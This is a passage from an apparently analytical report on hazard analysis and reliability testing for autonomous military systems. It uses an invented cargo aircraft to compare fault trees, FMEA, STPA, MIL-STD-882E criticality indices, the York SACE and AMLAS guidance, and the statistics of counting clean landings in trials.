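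The danger to the public may still grow in practice. A commander who would cancel a crewed delivery of office furniture on a foggy night might let an uncrewed flight go ahead because it looks harmless, although the drivers below are no safer than before. Cheaper flights could also increase landings from 500 a year to 2,000. Both effects would be just as likely with a remotely controlled aircraft, so they result from removing the crew rather than from autonomy. The crew's exposure changes in kind because it falls to zero, while the risk to everyone else changes only in degree and may rise or fall.

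### Intended harm and the undefended threat

Unlike the cargo aircraft, many defence systems are meant to hurt people, which complicates the usual definition of risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers who work on automated driving, separates three kinds of harm: unintended harm that the system causes, intended harm to whatever poses a threat, and harm that the threat itself would cause.

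Braun and colleagues use the example of a ground-based air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming aircraft or other airborne targets. Unintended harm includes a missile that launches without a command, a missile that misses and hits the ground, and debris that falls on a town after a successful interception. Even a system kept in storage could injure someone in a transport or maintenance accident. Intended harm is the destruction of the target. A strict civilian definition would count this as a risk to be reduced, but eliminating it would leave the system without a purpose. Braun and colleagues would leave it to military decisions and the law of armed conflict. The remaining harm is what the attacker would do if nobody stopped the attack. Deploying the system may reduce that harm, but the system may also become a target or contribute to an escalation.

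The harm from an undefended threat is much harder to estimate than the other two. Engineers can test how often a missile misfires, but they can see only part of an enemy's plans and have to predict the rest. The system may also change those plans, by deterring an attack or by encouraging the enemy to build more missiles. Development can take decades, so designers have to guess what threats the system will face once it is built.

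A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on that guess. Suppose an air-defence battery causes 0.05 accidental deaths a year, whether or not anyone attacks. An attack would kill 40 people without the battery and nine with it, including one killed by falling debris. The battery therefore saves 31 lives per attack, and it saves more people than it kills if attacks come more often than about once in 620 years. One analyst might expect an attack every 50 years and another every 5,000, and no accident record could show which was right. Someone who wanted the battery could justify it by choosing the 50-year forecast.

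A favourable total can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Braun and colleagues cite "risk subsidy", in which a system does well overall but behaves unacceptably in particular conditions. They argue that their own method avoids this because it weighs the benefit and the collateral damage within the same scenario. That argument is weaker when the debris falls on a village that the attack would never have reached, because the villagers bear a risk for the benefit of the city behind them, even if both belong to one scenario.

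The paper is a conceptual proposal with no trial or accident data, and its categories apply to conventional air defence as much as to autonomous systems. They reflect a difference in kind between defence equipment and most civilian equipment. Autonomy mainly affects who draws the line between intended and unintended harm. An operator who picks the target decides in each case whose death counts as intended. When software picks the target, people have made that decision in advance and in general terms, and the software has to apply it to an aircraft that nobody has yet seen. If the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, every death will be unintended, even if the missile works perfectly.

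## Hazard analysis before a system is built

Engineers can work out how an aircraft might kill someone while it exists only as drawings, with no flying hours, near misses or accidents to learn from. This is the cheapest time to do so, because they can change the design by redrawing it. The rest of the safety case depends on the list of hazards they produce. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody tests for it, sets a limit against it or takes ownership of the risk.

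### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the accident is the cargo aircraft losing all power above the landing pad. The aircraft can fly on either of its two batteries, so the analyst joins the two battery failures with an AND gate, which requires both to happen. Both batteries feed the motors through one connector, and the aircraft falls if that connector breaks, so the analyst adds the connector failure through an OR gate.

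If each battery fails independently in 1 of every 10,000 landings, both fail together in 1 of every 100 million. If the connector fails in 1 of every million, the aircraft loses power about 1.01 times per million landings. At 500 landings a year, that is once in roughly 2,000 years. Nearly all of the risk comes from the connector, so a second connector would help far more than a third battery.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail and traces what each failure would do to the aircraft. The landing camera might send no picture, a blurred picture or a frozen one. The frozen picture is probably the most dangerous, because it would keep showing an empty pad after a soldier had walked onto it. A variant called FMECA covers only the failures that could lead to a critical loss.

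Software fits badly into both methods. The Department of Defense warns in MIL-STD-882E that historical data cannot supply the probability that a software function will fail, because most software is specific to one application. Slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, describe the usual workaround, which is to assume that the software always fails and enter a probability of 1. If the landing software sits alone under an OR gate, the tree then predicts an accident on every landing. If it sits under an AND gate with a separate detector that misses 1 person in 1,000, the calculated probability of an accident is 1 in 1,000 whenever somebody is on the pad, and the whole reduction is attributed to the detector. This assumption is suitably cautious, but it gives excellent and terrible landing software the same score.

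### Accidents in which every part works

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) criticises fault trees and FMEA for assuming that accidents begin when a component fails, and that engineers can study components separately and then combine the results. These assumptions were roughly true of electromechanical machines. They are much less true of machines full of software, whose parts can each meet their requirements and still cause an accident together.

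In one of their examples, US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. As part of a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the weapon software would substitute a better-placed missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

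The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected these signals but had not written them into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson and Thomas go too far when they say that the older methods cannot identify such causes. A careful analyst might have written "false touchdown signal" in an FMEA table. Failure trees can also include human and organisational causes. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, US Naval Postgraduate School, 2021) presents trees for AI aids in three invented air and missile defence scenarios. The causes examined include operators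 who distrusted the AI, flawed training data, and a conflict between strategic and regional priorities.

The main weakness of these methods is that an analyst who goes through a parts list asking how each part could break has little reason to ask what happens if the software correctly follows a bad rule. Most of the new dangers of an autonomous aircraft arise this way.

### STPA and the choice of landing site

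System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the four-step method taught in the handbook, starts with how a system is controlled rather than how it might fail. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situations, then work out why a person or machine might give them.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the cargo aircraft, the main one is the death or injury of anybody on the pad or the road, and others are the loss of the aircraft and of its cargo. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. Three would do here:

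- The aircraft is landing within 15 metres of a person.
- The aircraft is flying low over the road.
- The aircraft has too little charge to reach a clear site.

The list of hazards excludes "the camera fails", which is a cause of a hazard, and "the aircraft is in the air", which nobody wants to prevent. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, and they ban the word "unsafe" from the descriptions because it hides the condition to prevent. Reversing each hazard gives a first safety constraint, such as "the aircraft must not land within 15 metres of a person".

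**The control structure.** The analysts next draw a diagram of who controls what. The duty holder at the base sets the rules for flights, the remote pilot approves or cancels each landing, the landing software picks a site and commands the descent, and a flight controller adjusts the rotors. Commands run down the diagram, and feedback such as rotor speeds, camera pictures and reports of near misses runs back up.

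Each controller, human or software, acts on a "process model", its current picture of what it controls. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) explains that in a lander crash like the Mars one, the computer's process model changed to "on the ground" while the spacecraft was still in the air.

Analysts can spot a problem from the drawing before they analyse any commands. The ground party has the best view of the pad, but in this design its only link is a radio to the remote pilot. If a soldier sees a child climbing the fence, the warning can reach the software only through the pilot.

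**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be dangerous in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each entry must state the circumstances, because a command that was always dangerous would be left out of the design. The table applies these four categories to the landing.

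| Problem | Unsafe control action | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software does not break off the landing when a person comes within 15 metres during descent | The software must break off whenever a person comes within 15 metres during descent |
| Wrong circumstances | The software selects a site while a person is within 15 metres of it | The software must select only sites with nobody within 15 metres |
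| Wrong circumstances | The software selects a gap in the traffic on the road | The software must never select the road or its verge |
| Wrong direction | The software breaks off along a path that crosses low over the road | Every break-off path must stay clear of the road |
| Too late | The software breaks off when the aircraft no longer has the height or charge to climb away | The software must finish checking for people while the aircraft can still reach another site |
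| Too early | The software starts the descent before a departing lorry has left the pad | The software must wait until every vehicle has left |
| Stopped too soon | The software cuts rotor power before the aircraft is resting on the ground | The software must maintain rotor power until the aircraft is resting on the ground |
| Too early | The remote pilot approves a site before the ground party has reported it clear | The pilot must wait for the ground party's report |

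Breaking off a landing appears in the table three times, although it is normally the safe thing to do. The requirements can also conflict. If a soldier steps onto the pad when the aircraft has enough charge for only one approach, the software has to choose between landing near the soldier and running out of power somewhere else. The fifth requirement is meant to prevent this situation, and engineers can still meet it at this stage by fitting a larger battery.

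**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe command might occur. Take the first row of the table. A soldier who has been crouching behind a crate stands up when the aircraft is ten metres above the pad, and the aircraft keeps descending. Possible reasons include:

- The camera has failed.
- The crate hid the soldier, and no sensor views the pad from the side.
- The software ignores anything it detects for less than half a second, because engineers did not want it to react to birds.
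- The soldier is wearing camouflage, which the software classifies as netting.
- The software still has the pad marked as clear because the remote pilot approved it a minute ago.

An ordinary parts-based FMEA would list only the failed camera. Analysts must also consider correct commands that do not have the intended effect. For example, the software might order a climb that the aircraft performs too slowly because it is fully loaded on a hot day. Analysts can use each scenario to identify a remedy, such as a camera on a mast beside the pad or a lower weight limit in summer.

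STPA excludes likelihood by design. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and tell analysts to list a dangerous command even when a safeguard already exists. That keeps people from dismissing a hazard too early, but a British duty holder also needs likelihood for the risk grid. The table shows that the aircraft could land on a soldier, but not whether to expect that once a year or once a century.

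### How the methods compare

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with established methods such as fault trees and FMECA. In all of them, they report, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found, and took much less time and money. It also found many more scenarios, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause.

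The handbook gives no number of studies, hazards or hours to support that claim, and Leveson developed the method. An earlier paper, Leveson (2003), also described an STPA analysis as "more comprehensive and complete" than a fault tree. Its second example used STPA to guide the design of a public water system, including the organisations that run it, so the method had been applied beyond aircraft and weapons by 2003.

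The handbook's worked example of an airliner's automatic brakes lists five reasons why the brake software might receive no touchdown signal after landing. Two are component failures, in the wheel-speed sensors and in the switches that detect the ground. In the other three, every part works, but the wheels skim over a wet runway, a filter delays the speed reading, or a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals. A failure-based analysis could easily stop at the two component failures. The example illustrates the types of cause that STPA adds, but STPA's inventors chose it and the list is open-ended.

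A higher count of unsafe control actions would also need careful interpretation. The landing table has eight, but splitting "a person" into soldiers, children and cyclists would turn several of its rows into three each without making anyone safer. The blind comparison is a better test, because both teams are judged against the same accident, which has already happened. A convincing version would report how many such accidents each team looked for and how many it found.

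The case for using STPA on an autonomous aircraft therefore rests mostly on its logic, which is good because it makes people ask about wrong decisions. A sensible team would use it alongside the fault tree, which showed that the connector mattered more than the batteries and by how much.

### Software control categories

American programmes deal with the missing probabilities in another way. Under MIL-STD-882E, developers decide how thoroughly to check software based on how bad the accident could be and how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. The standard defines five categories of control, and the right-hand column of the table shows how the cargo aircraft's software might fall into each.

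| Category | Meaning | At the invented base |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect a problem and step in before an accident | The software picks a site and lands, with no independent check |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software is in control, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | A separate detector can halt the descent |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Somebody or something else must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazard | The software proposes a site, the pilot must confirm it, and separate sensors check for people and traffic |
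| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | The software suggests tidier places to unload after landing |
| 5. No safety impact | The software has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | The software records delivery times |

The categories define autonomy by how much opportunity people have to stop the software, regardless of how difficult its decisions are. A car's airbag controller follows a fixed rule, but it could fall into category 1 because it fires the airbag before anybody could intervene. An aircraft that makes sophisticated choices could fall into category 3 if it has to wait for a pilot's confirmation.

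Category and severity together give a "software criticality index", where 1 demands the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **4** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **5** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. The American standard classes a single death as catastrophic, so landing software in category 1 or 2 gets index 1. Adding a detector that can halt the descent may save lives, but developers must still do all the analysis and testing required at index 1.

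The index does not measure risk, but a programme that leaves index 1 work unfinished must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then has to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. Software that nobody can fully analyse may therefore still enter service if a sufficiently senior person accepts the risk.

This matters for machine learning because analysing the code of a neural network reveals little about what it will do. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, Naval Postgraduate School symposium, 2021) concludes that completing index 1 work on a machine learning function would probably be impossible. The paper proposes giving the function less control. If designers can move a potentially fatal function from category 1 or 2 to category 3, it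 drops to index 2 and no longer needs code analysis.

They developed the idea using a fictional system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person. Each robot navigates by satellite until the last stretch, when a neural network steers it and recognises the recipient. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident.

The paper makes six recommendations. Three concern whether and how to use the learned function:

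1. Identify functions whose algorithms come from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the cases they will meet.
2. Ask whether ordinary code could do the job instead.
3. Justify the function's autonomy by documenting whether a person or conventional equipment could check it.

The other three recommendations guide the analysis of the learned function, including whether corrupted inputs would require different training data and whether the data resemble conditions in service. For the cargo aircraft, the second recommendation is again a reason to use a marked pad with a homing beacon, although detecting people on the pad is much harder with ordinary code.

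Asking whether the autonomy is necessary is excellent advice, but moving a system to category 3 is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Index 2 still requires an analysis of the design, and the paper lists as an open question what that could mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. Moving to a lower category also reduces danger only if the added check works, and a pilot who approves every site within a second meets the formal requirement of category 3 without protecting anyone. Because the robots were fictional, the paper could not measure whether its recommendations prevented accidents.

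Others are also trying to add detail to MIL-STD-882E. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for defining few specific measures to match each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a car industry standard. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, describes work by the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, which faces pressure to field new capabilities quickly with limited resources.

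### The York methods

Researchers at the University of York have gone further in specifying what evidence developers should produce. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that established principles, such as removing single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, but that existing methods need additions or revisions. York's SACE guidance covers a whole system in its surroundings, and its AMLAS guidance covers a component that uses machine learning.

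*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of SACE. It has eight stages, which developers repeat as the design changes. Each stage ends with a written argument that links its evidence to a claim in the safety case.

| SACE stage | Evidence that developers must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A description of the autonomous functions, a model of the operating conditions, a set of scenarios, and reports checking the model and scenarios |
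| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of the system's decisions, a list of hazardous scenarios, and a report checking the list |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Safety requirements for the whole system, any tighter limits for use after a fault, and a justification of both |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each level of the design, and a report showing that they preserve the intent of the level above |
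| 5. Design | The design, a log of key decisions, their justification, and an independent review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | A safety analysis of each level of the design, with the changes or new requirements that follow |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Evidence that the system recognises the edge of its permitted conditions, crosses it safely, and keeps risk to a minimum beyond it |
| 8. Verification | A test strategy, a justification of the chosen tests, and the results |

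The second stage deals most directly with autonomy. For each decision, analysts compare the real situation with the system's internal picture of it, then consider every option open to the system. Hawkins and colleagues give an extract from a table of these combinations for an office robot that may have an object in its path. Four of the extract's nine rows end in a collision. In two of those four, the robot correctly detects the object but carries on, a failure that tests of the detector alone would miss.

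In the sixth stage, developers can use an older technique called HAZOP, in which analysts apply a list of guide words to each part of a design. Hawkins and colleagues adapt the words to machine perception. "Part of" might mean that the system detects only a soldier's legs, and "other than" might mean that it classifies the soldier as a crate. They also suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". With these changes, analysts can use a technique built for conventional machines to find some of the new hazards of autonomous systems.

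*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies once a safety requirement has been assigned to a machine-learned component. It divides the work of assuring that component into six stages.

| AMLAS stage | Evidence that developers must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's role and setting, and the safety requirements it must meet |
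| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, with a check that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | Justified requirements for the data, separate sets for development, internal tests and verification, and a check of each set |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of development choices, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept away from the developers, and a log of how the testers obtained them |
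| 6. Deployment | Results from the model running inside the whole system, and a log of its erroneous behaviour |

For the cargo aircraft, the process might start with the requirement to break off when a person comes within 15 metres. The team could turn this into a measurable target, for instance that the detector must miss no more than 1 person in 1,000 from a height of 30 metres, including at dusk and when a crate hides half the body. The data must then include many images of half-hidden people at dusk. An assessor can trace the requirement to these images and the test results, although nobody can trace it to specific lines of code in the network.

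Defence companies have begun to combine these methods. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a conference talk by a safety engineer at Thales, described aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and using STPA to identify hazards. The framework requires stronger assurance as people move from approving each action to only watching the system. The talk's published outline gives no hazard counts.

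Both York methods structure the evidence, but a badly chosen target can still pass every stage with flawless documentation. SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of defining it with a UK public consultation on driverless cars, in which none of the three standards offered won majority support: driving as well as a competent and careful driver, causing no at-fault accidents, and driving better than the average driver.

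### No list is provably complete

The main objection to all these methods is that analysts cannot show they have found every hazard. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, which seems logically right. But the proof covers only the ways a command can go wrong. People at the base still have to think of the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe, such as when a child is on the fence.

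Hawkins and colleagues concede in SACE that in a complex, open setting such as a city street, there are too many scenarios to specify exhaustively. An earlier paper, *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, says that completely defining the setting in which a system can operate safely may be "intractable". A model with too little detail may list "walls" but miss glass ones, which some sensors cannot detect, or list "people" but miss differences between adults and children. Adding too much detail makes the number of combinations unmanageable.

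The usual response is to restrict the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may operate. Suppose ten conditions at the base matter, such as light, rain, wind and traffic, and each has three possible values. That makes 59,049 combinations, and at 500 landings a year the aircraft would need 118 years to encounter each one once. If the duty holder allows flights only in daylight, dry weather and light wind, with the road closed and the pad fenced, five conditions are fixed and 243 combinations remain, which the aircraft could in principle encounter in about six months.

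This reply is strong for known hazards but weaker for unknown ones, because the people who listed the hazards also set the boundary. If nobody thought the height of the crates mattered, the permitted conditions won't mention it, and the aircraft will land beside tall crates while obeying every limit. Hawkins and colleagues therefore also want designs that can cope with surprises by using different kinds of sensor and a runtime monitor, which is a separate component that checks the system's behaviour against set limits.

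Conventional aircraft have incomplete hazard lists too, as the Nimrod's safety case showed, but an omission is more dangerous when no crew is aboard to deal with it.

Monitoring after the aircraft enters service can find some of the missing hazards. SACE suggests checking the scenario list against data from systems in operation, and a log of abandoned landings might soon show that tall crates were a problem. But people on the pad are exposed while that data is being collected, and some hazards do not appear in it. If the aircraft lands five metres from a soldier it never detected, its log will show a normal landing. A camera on a mast beside the pad would record the near miss, but somebody would have to foresee the need for one and install it.

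## How much trials and simulation can prove

A hazard list shows how the cargo aircraft might kill someone, but the duty holder also has to judge how often it would. A new autonomous aircraft has no failure records like those kept for helicopter gearboxes, so its developers have to fly or simulate it and count what goes wrong.

### Counting clean landings

If p is the unknown chance that any one landing is unsafe, the chance that n landings in a row are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. An aircraft that lands unsafely 1 time in 100 would still have a 90% chance of completing ten landings safely and a 37% chance of completing a hundred, so short trials often fail to detect unsafe aircraft.

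Testers usually want enough landings that an aircraft with a failure rate of p would have no more than a 5% chance of passing. They can then claim with "95% confidence" that the true rate is below p. The number of landings follows in three lines:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05)

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The inequality sign reverses in the last line because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a rate of 1 in 100, the answer is 298.07, so the aircraft needs 299 clean landings. For 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995. Dividing three by the rate gives a good approximation.

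"95% confidence" means that at least 95% of aircraft that are as bad as the limit, or worse, would have failed the test. It does not mean that the aircraft has a 95% chance of being safe.

Suppose one unsafe landing in 20 kills a member of the public. A single public death is "catastrophic" on the military aviation grid, so the risk's class depends on how often such a death might happen.

| Clean landings | Time needed at 500 a year | Unsafe landings, at most | Public deaths, at most | Likelihood | Class of risk |
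|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 7 months | 1 in 100, or five a year | One in 4 years | Remote | High |
| 2,995 | 6 years | 1 in 1,000, or one every two years | One in 40 years | Improbable | Medium |

The rating changes from high to medium after 748 clean landings, about a year and a half, when the upper bound drops below one death in ten years. The bounds are not estimates of the actual risk. After 299 clean landings, the aircraft might be a hundred times safer than the table suggests, but that is too few landings to show it.

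The bound on risk depends as much on the figure of one death per 20 unsafe landings as on the number of clean landings. If the true figure is one in 5, the bound after 2,995 clean landings is one death in ten years, which is again on the border of high risk. The trial can't establish the true figure either, because a trial without unsafe landings gives no evidence of how often they cause deaths.

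A safe enough aircraft can also fail the trial. If its true rate is one unsafe landing in 200, half the first limit of 1 in 100, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 landings without a failure. After one unsafe landing, the testers need 473 landings in total, with no further failures, to make the same claim. They should decide what counts as unsafe before the trial, because after 280 safe landings they will be tempted to explain away an unsafe one.

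### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every landing as an independent trial. Suppose the team makes ten landings a day for 30 days, and the aircraft depends so heavily on the day's light that all ten landings succeed or fail together. The 300 landings then amount to 30 trials, which support a claim of about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. Real landings would probably be only partly linked. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such links by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. Assessors then have to state how confident they are that runs are linked, and in which direction.

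The trials must also resemble conditions in service. If a soldier crouches behind a crate in 1 of every 1,000 landings, a trial of 299 ordinary landings has a 74% chance of never including one. Testers can instead hide a dummy behind a crate in every landing. If the aircraft breaks off all 299 landings, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 crouching soldiers. Since a soldier crouches there in only 1 landing in 1,000, this cause would then produce fewer than 1 unsafe landing in 100,000. Staged trials need far fewer landings than waiting for soldiers to crouch by chance, but they cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and the result depends on how often those dangers occur. If taller crates hid a soldier in 1 of every 50 landings, the bound would rise to 1 in 5,000.

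*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warned that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the two. An engineer can test a metal part under more stress than it will meet in use and infer that it will survive less. Software often has no equivalent of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events, and an environment that looks easier may contain the combination that makes it fail.

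Finally, the aircraft must stay the same throughout. When a trial reveals a fault, engineers fix it, and the repaired aircraft is, strictly speaking, a new one. Most statistical models assume that the fix works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it.

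### The classic limits

Civil aviation targets are much stricter than 1 in 1,000. A common one allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this target would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a sound estimate.

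Software improves as engineers remove its faults, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement using data from an earlier experiment. Between the removal of a program's first bug and its sixth, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

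Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns at more modest levels of reliability. Between the 80th and 130th failures in tests of a command and control system, the total running time rose from 20,567 units to 74,364, but the estimated time to the next failure rose only from 490 units to 1,054. Returns diminish because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

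They also give a simple rule for an assessor who starts with no idea how reliable a program is. If the program runs without failure for some period, it has a 50:50 chance of running without failure for the same period again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the evidence supports no more than an even chance of another 1,000.

The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, applied the formula above to the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. (Driverless fleets have since built up long safety records, but mostly by carrying the public.)

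Measuring a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit, and it takes longer still for safer systems because they fail less often. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving and about 96 fatal accidents. For a cargo aircraft that makes one unsafe landing in 1,000, the same precision would require about 96,000 landings, or 192 years of landings at the base.

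Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody could prove anything. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money. A duty holder who needs to demonstrate 1 in 1,000 could do so in six years with one aircraft, or in one year with six identical ones. Military requirements are also often looser than civil ones, because designs sophisticated enough to survive an enemy tend to be less simple and conservative than safety would dictate.

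### Adding other evidence

Before a trial, the duty holder at the base will already have the hazard analysis, the results of staged trials and perhaps the record of a similar aircraft. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the results of the landings. The assessor writes down a prior belief about the failure rate, and a formula updates it after each result. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors have grounds for such detail. If they choose a curve because it is convenient, most of the confidence in the result may come from that choice without anyone noticing.

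Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that they can defend, such as "I am 80% sure that the rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000", instead of a complete prior. The assessor then calculates the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to driverless cars, and argues that operational evidence matters more as machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance.

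Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cargo aircraft's landings are unsafe. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad aircraft is hardest to tell from a good one. The table shows how many clean landings would then raise the assessor's belief in the claim to 95%.

| Prior belief that the rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000 | Clean landings needed | Time at 500 a year |
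|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 6.5 years |
| 80% | 1,731 | 3.5 years |
| 90% | 830 | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 0 | None |

Good prior evidence could save the base years of trials. But an assessor who starts 95% confident needs no landings, and starting at 90% instead of 80% halves the trial. A team running late has an obvious reason to find 90% plausible. An earlier paper on the method, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), accepts that for the strictest targets the prior evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs.

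Such beliefs are difficult to justify. A manufacturer might point out that all eight of its previous products met their safety targets. If an assessor starts with no opinion of the manufacturer's methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for n successes in n attempts, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), gives the ninth product a 90% chance of meeting its target. This assumes that the ninth product resembles the first eight, which is doubtful if it is the manufacturer's first autonomous one.

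Engineers can also multiply the failure rates of two detectors to estimate how often both will fail, but only if the failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, pairs of programs written by separate teams did better than single programs, but by much less than independence would imply. Failures coincide because some inputs are harder than others. A soldier in camouflage at dusk, for example, is difficult for both detectors, so testers have to test the pair together.

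Even rough estimates of software reliability are worth making. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that they help to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A duty holder who has no idea how often the landing software fails can't judge whether a £60,000 pad is worth building. Ashmore shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but doubts that they always can, so standards are unlikely to require it. A team that only follows the standard may therefore miss a cheap way to reduce the risk.

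### Why defence strains the assumptions

Military systems often undergo few trials. Each missile can be fired only once, and 20 firings without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14 in 100.

Software updates are frequent. If the cargo aircraft gets a new version every month, it makes about 42 landings on each one. If the base restarts its count with every version, the most it can ever show is that fewer than 7 in 100 landings are unsafe, however many years the aircraft flies. Restarting the count is too strict when an update changes only the radio, but counting every earlier landing is too lenient when an update replaces the vision software.

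*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses the related problem of moving a driverless car to a new area. Its method gives the old evidence partial weight and again takes the least favourable prior. An assessor might, for example, count 1,000 landings at one base as 400 at another. This makes the judgement visible, which improves on the current practice of counting old evidence either in full or not at all, but someone still has to justify the figure of 400. The paper illustrates the method with a numerical example rather than data from a real move.

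Secrecy keeps countries from pooling their evidence. If ten countries each flew the same aircraft 500 times a year, they would together make 2,995 landings in about seven months. They could use that total only if they shared data on their failures, software versions and operating conditions, and armed forces have good reasons not to publish what defeats their equipment.

The most serious problem with the formula is that it assumes situations arise by chance, whereas an enemy can create them deliberately. Suppose the cargo aircraft mistakes a certain pattern of tarpaulin on the road for a landing pad. In peacetime this hardly matters, because the pattern occurs naturally only once in a million landings. But an enemy who discovers the error can lay out a tarpaulin in that pattern every day, and the thousands of earlier safe landings would then no longer indicate the risk.

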